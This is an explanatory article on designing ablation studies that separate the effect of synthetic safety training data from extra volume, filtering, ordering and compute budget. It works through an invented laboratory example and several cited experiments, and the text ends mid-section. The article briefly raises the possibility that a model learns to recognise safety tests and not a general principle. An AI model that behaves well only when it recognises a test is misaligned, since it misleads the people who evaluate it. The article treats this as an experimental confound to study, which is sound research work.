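# Separating a training method's effect from the effect of extra data in language-model ablation studies

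## What an ablation study compares and how extra data misleads it

An ablation study removes or replaces one part of a system to measure how much the system's performance depends on it. The computer scientist Allen Newell named the technique in 1975, by analogy with studies in biology, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). In language-model research, the part is often a component of training, such as a dataset, a filter, or a whole training stage.

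Such studies become difficult when a new training method also adds data. A laboratory that wants a safer model may write down some principles, have a language model generate thousands of conversations that apply them, filter out the worst, and train on the rest. If the trained model behaves better, the principles may be the cause, but so may the additional text or the filtering. A developer who misidentifies the cause will reuse the wrong part of the method in the next model.

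### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Midtraining continues this next-token training on a smaller, more specialised mixture, often including code, mathematics and instructions. The term has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for an intermediate phase that mixes specialised data with general pretraining data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

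The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which published the data and code for every stage of an open model family, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining, about a sixtieth as much. Fine-tuning sets are smaller still, and researchers usually count them in examples. A few thousand extra conversations would be a negligible share of a pretraining corpus but can be a sizeable part of a small fine-tuning set.

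### How developers make synthetic data

Synthetic data are training texts written by a language model. Developers use them where ordinary text is scarce. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of Tulu, an open fine-tuning collection of 0.94 million examples, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write prompts to fill gaps in mathematics, coding, safety and instruction following. Developers usually prompt a model to generate a draft, rewrite it, score it and filter out whatever scores badly.

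*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline from Anthropic. It produces documents about the company's "constitution", which sets out how its model Claude should think and behave. The researchers first ask Claude for about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and then for several subtypes of each, which gives several thousand. Claude drafts documents for every subtype, several at a time, because drafts from the same session are more likely to differ. A new instance of Claude checks each draft against the constitution and rewrites it. The last step scores the documents for consistency with the constitution, and only high-quality ones enter the training mix.

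The same team built conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude writes the user's message, then revises it to remove unnatural habits, such as users introducing themselves by name. It then answers the message with an added instruction to respond in line with the constitution, and rewrites its answer with the relevant section of the constitution in its context. The finished conversation therefore reflects decisions about which dilemmas to cover, which model to use as the writer, what to include in its context, and how heavily to revise.

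Scoring can be mechanical. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns pretraining documents into question-answer pairs. A small judge model then rates each pair from 1 (irrelevant or off-topic) to 5 (answers the query without padding or vagueness), and the pipeline keeps pairs that score at least 4. The pool is all the pairs generated before this step, and the judge's rating is the quality score.

### What changes between "with" and "without"

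Each training condition in an ablation study is called an arm. One arm uses the new method, and another, the baseline, does not. The difference between their results measures the method's effect only if the arms are otherwise the same. Any other difference between the arms that could explain the result is a confound.

An ablation of a filter or a rewriting step can come close to this ideal. The researcher runs the pipeline again without the step, trains a second model on the output, and keeps the rest of the recipe the same, though removing a filter also changes how many examples survive. An ablation of the synthetic data as a whole is much further from the ideal. Suppose the baseline trains on a base set, and the other arm trains on the same base set plus synthetic conversations. The content differs, as intended, but the enlarged arm also has more examples and more tokens. It takes more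 training steps as well, unless the researcher adjusts the number of passes over the data or the number of examples per step. Part of its text also comes from a different source, with its own typical length, tone and layout.

An ablation may replace a part when removing it would change too much at once. *AblationBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that plan ablations, includes a reminder of this in its instructions. Choosing a replacement for synthetic data is harder than it looks, because every substitute has its own content, length and author.

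Borrowing a baseline from another paper does not help. According to Djuhera and colleagues, studies of fine-tuning data use different models, training settings and data mixtures, and often don't report which ablations decided the mixture. They kept the model and settings the same and trained on Tulu and on SmolTalk, a rival collection of about 1.04 million examples. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the average over 14 benchmarks was 50.3 for Tulu and 51.4 for SmolTalk. This is a fair comparison for anyone choosing between the two datasets, but it doesn't show what caused the difference in scores. About 95% of Tulu's conversations have a single exchange, while 70% of SmolTalk's have several. Tulu also devotes a larger share of its examples to mathematics, and SmolTalk is about a tenth larger. Any of these differences could have produced the one-point gap or hidden a larger one.

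Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) lists failure to identify the sources of empirical gains as one of four bad habits in the field. Papers would propose many changes at once without proper ablations, when sometimes a single change had produced all the gains. The main example was a re-examination by Melis and colleagues of published improvements that the original papers had credited to new network architectures. The gains came from better tuning of the training settings, and in a fair comparison the LSTM, a design hardly modified since 1997, performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt called ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and they conceded that the effort can outweigh the benefit. A breakthrough paper on image recognition had combined several techniques without ablations, and although some later proved unnecessary,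 waiting for the experiments might not have been worth it.

A recent case shows the same problem with data instead of architectures. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the claim that models learn language better after a short opening phase on artificial sequences. (Computer programs produce these sequences, such as nested brackets or the evolving grids of a cellular automaton, so they are synthetic in a wider sense than text from a language model.) The team first reproduced an earlier gain, in which the opening phase lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 5.4%. They then made one change unrelated to the artificial data, starting the model's token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, from smaller random values. Both arms improved, but the baseline improved more, which closed the gap.

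They also tested the opening phase with total computation held equal, so that any computation used on artificial sequences was unavailable for natural text. Under this condition, the phase never beat plain natural-language training at predicting natural text. When the phase was added to a fixed amount of natural text, it still helped at 50 and 100 million tokens, even against the better baseline, but the benefit was gone by one billion. Whether the artificial data seem to help thus depends on how well the researchers set up the baseline and whether they let it use the spare computation to train on more natural text. Brackets and grids are very different from moral advice, so these results don't show that safety conversations are useless, but they do make a simple comparison between training with and without extra data hard to trust.

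### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a model on 50,000 ordinary conversations, such as requests for recipes, spreadsheet formulas and help with letters. It then runs the model through safety tests, each of which offers an opportunity to do something harmful or forbidden. The model does so in 20% of the tests, and this percentage is called its misalignment rate.

The laboratory uses another language model to generate 20,000 synthetic safety conversations. A judge scores each one for quality, and the laboratory keeps the 8,000 highest-scoring. It adds them to the 50,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tunes again from the same starting point. The misalignment rate falls to 10%.

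| | Baseline arm | Arm with safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Synthetic safety conversations | 0 | 8,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 58,000 |
| Steps, at 100 conversations per step and one pass | 500 | 580 |
| Share of data chosen by quality score | 0% | 14% |
| Misalignment rate | 20% | 10% |

The laboratory will want to attribute the ten-point drop to the safety content, on the grounds that the model learned from the conversations how to handle a harmful request and applied this in the tests. Even this explanation covers two possibilities. The model may have learned a principle that holds in situations unlike any in its training data, or the 8,000 conversations may happen to resemble the test scenarios, and the model has learned to recognise a type of test.

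The added volume could also explain the improvement. The enlarged arm was trained on 16% more conversations and for 16% more steps. Perhaps the baseline had not trained for long enough, and another 8,000 conversations about recipes and spreadsheets would also have made it better at following its instructions, including those that forbid certain actions. The laboratory can't check this because it has no model trained with those extra conversations.

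The style of the extra data may also affect the result. If the model that generated the safety conversations writes longer and more deliberate answers than those in the ordinary set, the trained model may learn that style along with the safety content. Learning to think a request through before acting on it could lower the misalignment rate by itself, and conversations about tax returns written by the same model might have taught this just as well.

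The filter kept 40% of the pool, and it may have mattered a great deal or not at all. The other 12,000 conversations may have been so vague or plainly wrong that a model trained on them would not have improved. Or any 8,000 conversations from the pool might have given the same 10% improvement, in which case the laboratory did not need the judge. Even if the filter had an effect, quality may not be the cause, since the high-scoring conversations might also be longer or favour certain subjects.

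The mix of training data also changed, with ordinary conversations falling from 100% to 86%. If some of those conversations encourage the model to go along with whatever a user asks, they now have less influence, and adding other material might have reduced that influence just as much.

Finally, the drop may be partly due to chance. For two models tested on *n* independent scenarios each, with misalignment rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference (roughly, the typical size of its chance variation) is √[*p*₁(1−*p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1−*p*₂)/*n*]. With 200 scenarios, rates of 20% and 10% mean 40 failures against 20, and the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap. With 50 scenarios, the same rates mean 10 failures against 5, the standard error is about 7 points, and two equally safe models would differ by ten points or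 more about one time in six. The formula doesn't account for randomness in training. Each run starts from a random value, the seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data can produce models with different misalignment rates. For this reason, Liu and colleagues averaged their midtraining results over five seeds, whereas the laboratory in the example has trained each arm only once.

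These causes can also act together. The safety content might help only in the well-written conversations that the filter kept, or only because the extra training steps let the model learn it. Comparing two arms gives a single measured difference, and no statistical analysis can divide it among half a dozen possible causes. To separate them, the laboratory has to train more models, starting with one that gets other data in place of the 8,000 safety conversations.

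## What the comparison model should be trained on instead

The data that replaces the 8,000 safety conversations determines which explanations the laboratory can rule out. A feature that two arms share, such as the amount of extra training, cannot explain a difference in their results. No single substitute matches the safety conversations in everything except the safety lesson, so the laboratory needs several control arms.

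### No extra data, repeated data or more ordinary data

The laboratory has already trained the base-only arm, so using it as the control requires no extra training. This control is enough for deciding whether to adopt the new content, the extra volume and the filter as a package.

Leaving data out of a long training run also shifts all the later text into different batches. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 2026) avoided this when they tested the effect of removing harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of their pretraining tokens. They left the documents in place but masked the loss on them, so the model received them as context without learning to predict them. Both arms went through identical batches, but the filtered arm learned from fewer tokens.

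Repeating some of the base data lengthens the baseline's training without adding new information. The laboratory would train the baseline on all 50,000 ordinary conversations, then on 8,000 of them a second time. If the safety arm still does better, the reason is not that it trained for longer.

This control can change a study's conclusion. In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) trained classifiers to sort patents for assistive technology into 64 categories. With 165 real patents, the BERT-for-Patents model reached a micro F1 of 0.120, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing labels. Adding more than 20,000 synthetic texts raised the score to 0.702, but repeating the same 165 patents until the training set was equally large gave 0.678. The original baseline had trained for at most about 110 steps (ten passes in batches of 16), so it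 had barely begun to learn. The remaining advantage of 0.024 is not much larger than the standard deviation between seeds, which was nearly 0.02 in each arm.

With ModernBERT, the same control led to the opposite conclusion. Repetition raised its score only from 0.314 to 0.354, while synthetic data raised it to 0.622. Some of the other ModernBERT results were traced to a numerical-precision fault, so this half of the comparison is less reliable. A laboratory therefore can't use an estimate of the volume effect from someone else's model.

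*Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (Brundage, 2026) also found that most of a gain came from repetition. Its models were trained to detect names and other identifying details in vets' notes. Adding synthetic notes until they made up about 90% of the training set raised F1 from 0.830 to 0.890, but repeating the real notes alone over a longer run raised it to 0.886.

Repeated data are a weak control because a model may gain little from text it has already learned. If the safety arm beats the repeated-data arm, perhaps any new text would have done so. The laboratory can test this with a volume control, which adds 8,000 new conversations from the same source as the original 50,000. Here "equal size" means an equal number of conversations, though the laboratory could match tokens or training steps instead. The volume control rules out extra training and the novelty of the examples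 as explanations for the safety arm's advantage. The advantage could still come from the subject, author or style of the safety conversations, or from the smaller share of ordinary data.

### Text on the same topic

To match subject and style too, the laboratory can have the same language model write 8,000 conversations about the same kinds of dilemma, equally long and deliberate, but without guidance on what to do. For example, the assistant might explain only what a privacy law covers. If the safety arm still does better, the cause is not the topic, the writing model's style, or the smaller share of ordinary conversations, which is 86% in both arms. Neutral text is hard to write, however, since even a dry account of privacy law implies that personal data deserve protection.

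*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a looser comparison of this kind. One data mix contained synthetic documents about specific high-stakes behaviours that worry safety researchers. Another contained about 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction with well-behaved AI systems written into the stories. The targeted documents worked much better, so favourable text about AI was not enough to produce their effect. But the two mixes differ in genre as well as in how directly they address those behaviours. The paper suggests two possible causes for the gap, the targeting and the density of information about how an AI system should behave.

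A stricter control keeps even the prompts the same. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), a model learns from a teacher model's choice between two ordinary words for each prompt. The control arms have the same prompts, vocabulary, number of examples, order and number of updates, and differ only in which word counts as the answer. One control randomises the choices to test whether the gain depends on the teacher's decision on each prompt. Another keeps how often each word is chosen overall but disagrees with the teacher on half the prompts, so word frequency can't explain the gain.

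The laboratory could adapt this idea by keeping all the requests and the same number of refusals, but assigning the refusals to requests at random. If the misalignment rate fell just as far, the model would probably have learned to refuse more often rather than to recognise when it should refuse.

An arm with the opposite message keeps the topic, author and length of the safety conversations but has the assistant argue for going along with the harmful request. A gap between this arm and the safety arm shows that the message affects the model, but not that the safety conversations help, because the opposite conversations may have made the other model worse. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) midtrained models on documents favouring either a set of rules or pure profit, and controlled for this possibility with a third arm trained on the same number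 of tokens of unrelated documents.

### Other examples from the pool

None of these arms tests the filter, so the laboratory also needs a control model trained on 8,000 conversations drawn at random from the pool of 20,000. These conversations have the same author and range of subjects as the pool, and there are as many of them as in the filtered set. Any difference beyond chance between this model and the one trained on the filtered set is then due to the selection, though not necessarily to the quality of the selected conversations.

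Comparison with a random draw can also show that a selection rule does harm. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares rules for choosing the examples from which a teacher model writes new training data. Random choice needed between 33% and 100% more data to match the best rule. But on Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, choosing by a reward model's scores (a reward model grades answers) was worse than choosing at random. The paper attributes this to the reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher.

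The laboratory could also train on 8,000 of the 12,000 conversations that the filter rejected. This gives the sharpest contrast, because a random draw will on average include 3,200 of the conversations that the filter kept. But it exaggerates the filter's value, since nobody who gives up filtering would train only on rejects. Suppose the misalignment rate depends linearly on the mix of kept and rejected conversations, and let *k* be the share of the pool that the filter keeps. Then

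*r*(random) − *r*(kept) = (1 − *k*) × [*r*(rejected) − *r*(kept)],

where *r* is the misalignment rate of each arm. With *k* = 0.4, the gap between filtered and random data is only 60% of the gap between filtered and rejected data. The rejected arm is useful for finding out whether the score has any bearing on safety at all, and the random arm for finding out what the filter contributes.

### The invented example, resolved

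Suppose the laboratory trains three more arms, and that it uses enough test scenarios and seeds for chance to play little part.

| Training data | Total conversations | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base only | 50,000 | 20% |
| Base + 8,000 more ordinary conversations | 58,000 | 17% |
| Base + 8,000 random from the pool | 58,000 | 12% |
| Base + 8,000 filtered | 58,000 | 10% |
| Base + all 20,000 unfiltered | 70,000 | 9% |

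Training on more ordinary conversations lowers the rate from 20% to 17%, so extra training accounts for 3 of the 10 points. Replacing those conversations with random ones from the pool lowers the rate to 12%, so synthetic safety content accounts for another 5. Choosing the conversations by score instead of at random lowers it to 10%, so selection accounts for the remaining 2. The safety content has the largest effect, but the original comparison made that effect look twice as large as it is.

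The five-point gain still includes any benefit from the synthetic author's style and from the smaller share of ordinary data. A comparison model trained on neutral text about the same topic would show how much of the gain came from these two sources.

The filter helps when the amount of data is held fixed. Training on the best 8,000 conversations gives a failure rate of 10%, 2 points lower than training on 8,000 random ones. Training on all 20,000 lowers the rate by 3 points, to 9%. Comparing only the last two rows would therefore make the filter look harmful, because those models differ in the amount of training data as well as in how it was selected.

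Both comparisons are useful, for different decisions. If the laboratory already has 20,000 conversations and can train on them all, it should skip the filter. If it can train on only 8,000, it should use the filter. To test the filter at the larger size, it would have to generate about 50,000 conversations, keep the best 20,000, and compare them with the 20,000 unfiltered ones.

The smaller effects take much more testing to establish than the original ten-point drop. With 200 scenarios per arm, the standard error of the difference between 12% and 10% is about 3 points, which is larger than the difference itself. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 2,000 scenarios per arm.

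### When the parts interact

The 3, 5 and 2 points add up to 10 because each is the difference between two neighbouring rows, so the sum doesn't show that each part has a fixed effect. The filter took off two points when the laboratory applied it to safety conversations, and it might take off more or less with other data.

A two-by-two design tests this by switching the method and the filter on and off separately. The laboratory already has three of the four arms. For the fourth, it collects 20,000 new ordinary conversations, has the same judge score them, and adds the best 8,000 to the base set. Suppose this arm has a misalignment rate of 17%.

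| Added to the base set | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 ordinary conversations | 17% | 17% |
| 8,000 safety conversations | 12% | 10% |

From the top-left cell, switching to safety content alone gains 5 points, switching on the filter alone gains nothing, and doing both gains 7. The extra 2 points are the interaction, which appears only when both parts are present. The breakdown therefore depends on the order in which the laboratory adds the parts. If it adds the content first, it credits 5 points to the content and 2 to the filter. If it adds the filter first, it credits all 7 to the content.

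If the fourth arm had scored 15%, the filter would have added 2 points in both rows. There would be no interaction, and the total gain would divide between the two parts in the same way whichever was added first. If the fourth arm had scored 13%, the separate gains of 5 and 4 points would have added up to more than the joint gain of 7, as happens when two parts partly do the same job.

Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale used to measure the filter's effect. Going from 12% to 10% removes a sixth of the failures. If the filter also removed a sixth of the failures in the ordinary arm, that arm's failure rate would fall from 17% to about 14%. The filter would then lower the failure rate by 2 points in one arm and nearly 3 in the other, so there would be an interaction in percentage points but none in proportions.

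An interaction is harder to detect than a simple difference because its estimate includes the chance error of four arms. Even with 2,000 scenarios per arm, the standard error for the 2-point interaction in the table is about 1.5 points. Some interactions are large enough to detect easily. In one experiment by Baines and colleagues, the effect of midtraining a model on documents about the rules depended heavily on the fine-tuning that followed. The midtrained model followed the rules 90% of the time if its fine-tuning examples fitted either motive, but only 13% of the time if 2% of those examples favoured profit.

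### Mixed in throughout or in a separate stage

Two arms can contain the same data and still differ in the order of training. The laboratory in the example shuffled its safety conversations into the ordinary ones. If it had trained on them in a separate stage at the end, the model might have behaved more safely just because they were the most recent. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) raises this possibility about its own late-stage data, but also cites earlier work in which late placement was somewhat less effective, so a researcher can't assume that the order favours either arm.

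*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) compares the two schedules in theory and in experiments. The theory concerns a linear model trained on real examples and on synthetic ones labelled by a slightly wrong teacher. Let δ be the difference between the teacher's parameters and the true ones, and *p* the synthetic share of the data. If training mixes the two kinds at random, the model's parameters end up off by *p*δ. Its error levels off at a floor proportional to *p*² and to the squared size of δ, however much data of the same mix the researcher adds. If all the synthetic examples come first, the later training on real ones gradually removes the teacher's influence, and the error goes to zero as both sets grow.

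For a model with a single parameter, Li and Zou derive exactly when a synthetic first stage helps:

δ² + σ²/*M* < (*w*₀ − θ)²

Here θ is the true value of the parameter, *w*₀ is its value before training, *M* is the number of synthetic examples and σ² is the noise in their labels. The left side is the expected squared distance from the truth after the synthetic stage, and the right side is the squared distance without that stage. More synthetic examples reduce the effect of the noise but not δ, so no number of them can make up for a teacher that is further from the truth than the untrained model.

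They then trained small language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. DistilGPT-2, a small older model, generated the synthetic text by continuing openings from the real articles with a high degree of randomness. The main model had 16.1 million parameters. Its training text was 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% synthetic, and training ran for one of twelve lengths, from 100 to 24,000 steps (up to 393 million tokens). In the mixed arms, real and synthetic steps alternated to keep the share constant, while in the two-stage arms all the synthetic steps came first. They measured the loss, or prediction error, on real articles.

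The mixed arms stayed worse than real-only training at every synthetic share, and the gap was widest at the largest shares. The two-stage arms had a smaller gap and came closer to the real-only result in long runs. Both schedules used the same proportions over the same number of steps, so the difference between them came from the order of the data. But the main comparison does not show synthetic text beating an equal amount of real text in either order.

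Another experiment kept the real text constant and added a stage of about 25 to 200 million synthetic tokens before it. Good synthetic text lowered the loss, medium-quality text helped a little when there was enough of it, and poor text raised the loss. The model trained only on real text had less training in total, so comparing against it alone can't separate the benefit of good text from that of a longer run. But poor text added the same amount of training and made the loss worse, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

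Yousefiramandi and Cooney found the reverse for their patent classifiers, where shuffling worked better than synthetic-first, real-first and alternating schedules. In their smallest setting, five passes over 165 real patents is only about 55 steps, at half the usual learning rate, which may be too little to undo the effects of the synthetic stage. WikiText-103 has far more real text for the second stage.

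Neither study measured safety, and the WikiText result may even have the opposite implication for safety training. Li and Zou count it as a success when later training on real text erases the influence of the synthetic text, but a laboratory that trains on its safety data first wants that data's influence to last.

Minder and colleagues tested the placement of safety data by inserting short first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, into about a tenth of the documents in a pretraining corpus. One arm received the reflections throughout pretraining and another only in the final phase, but both were trained to predict exactly the same tokens. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the early arm followed the constitution more closely and made risky choices in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often. With a smaller model and less data, the advantage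 in the dilemmas was only about 4 points. Less computation does not explain the late arm's weaker results on values, because it processed the annotated documents a second time as context. The late arm was better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, so testing only one placement would have missed some of what the reflections can do.

The laboratory can use another two-by-two design to study when the conversations should be added. It adds either safety or ordinary conversations, and either mixes them into the rest of the training data or saves them for a final stage. The arm with an ordinary final stage is needed because a separate stage often restarts the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In Li and Zou's analysis, such a restart makes a model forget its earlier training faster, whatever the new data contain.

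## Which budget to hold equal

The control arms so far each added 8,000 conversations to the base set, matching the safety arm in number of examples. But conversations vary in length, and quality scores often favour long ones. Suppose the conversations in the laboratory's pool of 20,000 average 500 tokens, while the 8,000 that the judge scored highest average 650. The filtered set then contains 5.2 million tokens, and a random draw of 8,000 contains about 4.0 million. The filtered arm had a misalignment rate 2 points lower than the random arm, but it also trained on 30% more synthetic text.

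The laboratory could enlarge the random draw until it has as many tokens as the filtered set, but the draw would then contain more conversations. Holding one budget equal usually makes another unequal, so the laboratory has to choose which to hold equal based on what it wants to decide.

### The invented example in tokens, steps and dollars

To match tokens, the laboratory divides 5.2 million tokens by 500 tokens per conversation and draws 10,400 conversations. At 100 conversations per step, training on them takes 104 steps, compared with 80 for the filtered set. Some training software instead fills each batch to a set number of tokens. With 50,000 tokens per batch, both sets take 104 steps, and only the number of conversations differs.

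Suppose the misalignment rate is 12% after training on 8,000 random conversations, 11% after training on the 10,400 conversations, and 10% after training on the filtered set. Then half of the filter's two-point advantage came from the extra text, and the other half came from something about the conversations it kept.

Neither draw accounts for the 12,000 conversations that the laboratory threw away. It generated 10 million tokens to obtain the 5.2 million in the filtered set. Holding the number of generated tokens equal means comparing the filtered set with the whole pool, which brought the rate down to 9%.

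A comparison in money also needs prices. Suppose generation costs $10 per million tokens and running the judge costs $1 per million tokens scored. The filtered set then costs $110, which would pay for 22,000 unfiltered conversations. If training costs $5 per million tokens, the filtered arm costs $136 in total. Generating and training on unfiltered text costs $15 per million tokens, so $136 pays for about 18,100 conversations. Including training costs favours the filter because the filtered arm trains on less text.

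| Held equal | Unfiltered conversations | Tokens | Steps | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 8,000 | 4.0M | 80 | Is a kept conversation worth more than an average one? |
| Tokens | 10,400 | 5.2M | 104 | Is the kept text better than an equal amount of average text? |
| Generation cost | 20,000 | 10.0M | 200 | Should the laboratory discard 60% of what it has generated? |
| Money, without training | 22,000 | 11.0M | 220 | Would the money for the judge do more good if spent on generation? |
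| Money, with training | 18,100 | 9.1M | 181 | Which recipe gives the safer model for the price? |

With 100 conversations per step, equal steps mean equal numbers of distinct examples if each arm makes one pass over its data, but not if an arm makes several. The laboratory could train on the filtered set for 200 steps, or two and a half passes, and compare it with a single pass over the whole pool. Both arms would then have the same generation budget and the same number of steps. The comparison would show whether a training run of that length works better when it repeats the best conversations or covers the whole pool once.

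### Tokens that the model learns to predict

Even a token-matched draw may not match the amount of training signal, because fine-tuning often computes its loss on the response alone. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, use the standard form of this loss,

*L* = −E[log π(*y* | *x*)],

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model assigns to the response given the prompt. The model processes the prompt as context but doesn't learn to write it.

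Suppose the user's message averages 150 tokens throughout the pool, so the kept conversations are longer only because their answers are. The average answer has 350 tokens in the pool and 500 in the filtered set. The filtered set then has 4.0 million response tokens and 8,000 random conversations have 2.8 million, a gap of 43% instead of 30%. The draw of 10,400 conversations has only 3.64 million, and the laboratory would need about 11,400 to match the filtered set.

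How the software averages the loss also matters. If it averages over all response tokens in a batch, a long answer influences the model more than a short one. If it averages within each conversation first, every conversation has the same weight, so the filtered set's longer answers give it no more total weight than 8,000 random conversations. A report that the arms had "equal tokens" is hard to interpret unless it also specifies which tokens the loss includes and how the software averages over them.

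### A fixed number of passes or a fixed number of steps

Brundage's veterinary study is a good example to follow because it tested the same kind of data under three budgets. Brundage had 1,249 labelled real notes and 10,382 synthetic ones, and trained PetBERT, a small language model for veterinary text, to find the identifiers in them. The main safety measure was leakage, the share of documents in which the model missed at least one identifier. A single missed name can make a document unsafe to release, even if the average score is good.

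In the first experiment, each arm trained for up to eight passes over its own data in batches of 16. The baseline arm used only the real notes, which fill 79 batches, so it could take at most 632 steps. The arm that added the whole synthetic pool could take up to 5,816 steps, about nine times as many. Early stopping may have shortened some runs.

The second experiment gave every arm 4,000 steps. The third held the number of notes constant and replaced real notes with synthetic ones.

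| Budget held equal | Training notes | F1 | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes (8) | Real only | 0.830 | 3.81% |
| | 50% synthetic | 0.866 | 3.55% |
| | 90% synthetic | 0.890 | 3.49% |
| Steps (4,000) | Real only | 0.886 | 3.50% |
| | 50% synthetic | 0.895 | 3.43% |
| | 90% synthetic | 0.865 | 3.44% |
| Number of notes | Real only | 0.847 | 3.64% |
| | 50% synthetic | 0.843 | 4.16% |
| | 95% synthetic | 0.820 | 5.45% |

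With passes held equal, synthetic notes appear to help on both measures. With steps held equal, the reduction in leakage disappears. The three arms differ by at most 0.07 points, while the standard deviation between seeds is at least 0.20. The half-synthetic arm keeps an F1 advantage of 0.009, but this is about 1.5 times its standard error over five seeds and could easily be chance. The arm with 90% synthetic notes does worse than real notes alone. It finds the same share of identifiers (recall) but flags more harmless text, which lowers its precision from 0.870 to 0.828. With the number of notes held equal, replacing real notes with synthetic ones clearly increases leakage.

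These results are consistent because each budget corresponds to a different situation. A clinic with a fixed set of real notes and plenty of computing time can add synthetic notes and lose nothing, though it could get most of the F1 gain by training for longer. A clinic that generates synthetic notes to avoid labelling real ones should expect more leaks. The leakage figures are comparable only within an experiment, since the real-only arm leaked 6.32% in another of Brundage's sweeps that was also trained by passes.

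Fixing the steps also changes how often the model sees each real note. In 4,000 steps a model processes 64,000 notes, which is about 51 passes over the real notes if it trains on those alone. In the 90% arm, the same number of steps covers the larger set five and a half times, so the model sees each real note about a ninth as often. The comparison measures whether a synthetic note is a better use of training time than another pass over a real one. It doesn't show what synthetic notes would add if the model still saw the real notes as often.

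PetBERT labels words in a text and doesn't write any, so the sizes of these effects may be a poor guide to those in a chat model. But for a model of any size, training for a fixed number of passes gives the larger dataset more steps. Repetition may well help a large model less. PetBERT could still benefit from dozens of passes over the same notes, while a large model may memorise a small set of conversations long before the fiftieth pass, and the synthetic data would then keep more of their advantage.

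### A fixed amount of generated data

Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *FLAMES*, used a 7-billion-parameter model to study how strictly to filter synthetic mathematics problems. They generated 150,000 problems, had another model write three solutions to each, and compared six rules for choosing which problems and solutions to keep. The strictest rule kept the 45,000 problems whose three solutions all reached the same answer. A majority rule kept the 90,000 with at least two matching answers. The loosest rule kept every problem with its first solution, right or wrong.

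The researchers trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on each resulting dataset and averaged its scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and MATH, a harder set. They then cut every filtered set to 45,000 problems and trained again.

| Rule | Problems kept | Score, all kept problems | Score, 45,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers agree | 45,000 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Model judges the problem solvable; best-scored solution | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
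| Model judges the problem solvable; first solution | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.4 |
| At least two answers agree | 90,000 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| No filter; first solution | 150,000 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| No filter; majority solution where there is one | 150,000 | 73.7 | 69.8 |

At equal size, reliable solutions gave no visible advantage. The strictest set scored 69.7, and a subsample of the unfiltered problems with their first solutions scored 69.6. With generation held fixed, the filters hurt because they left less training data. Seegmiller and colleagues concluded that covering more problems matters more than keeping only those with reliable solutions. They also pointed out that the filters may remove legitimate problems, especially harder ones.

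The conclusion is sound advice for someone who already has the 150,000 problems, but the experiment doesn't establish that variety is the cause. Every arm trained for five passes, so the model trained on the full set took 3.3 times as many steps as the one trained on the strictest set of 45,000. Matching the steps would have required nearly 17 passes over the smaller set. PetBERT improved a great deal when trained longer on the same notes, and DeepSeek-Math-7B might have improved somewhat too.

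Datasets with equal numbers of problems can also differ in how much they cost to generate. A developer who keeps the first solution to every problem needs one solution each, while the agreement rules need three, so the money saved could pay for more problems. Majority voting raised the unfiltered score from 73.0 to 73.7 but required 300,000 extra solutions, and a gap this small could come from the choice of test questions. With 1,319 questions in one test and 5,000 in the other, the standard error of a difference between two averages is roughly 0.8 points if the errors are independent. The 3.3-point gap between the strictest filter and no filter is about four times that standard error.

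### A fixed number of dollars

Costs differ far more when people write or label the data. Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference pairs, where a pair is a prompt and two answers, with the better one labelled. They estimated from a published crowdworking budget that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30. A synthetic pair, written by an 8-billion-parameter model and labelled by another, cost $0.0102 for general helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. For $100, a developer gets 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

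They fine-tuned three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the preferred answers, then applied direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A judge model compared each trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

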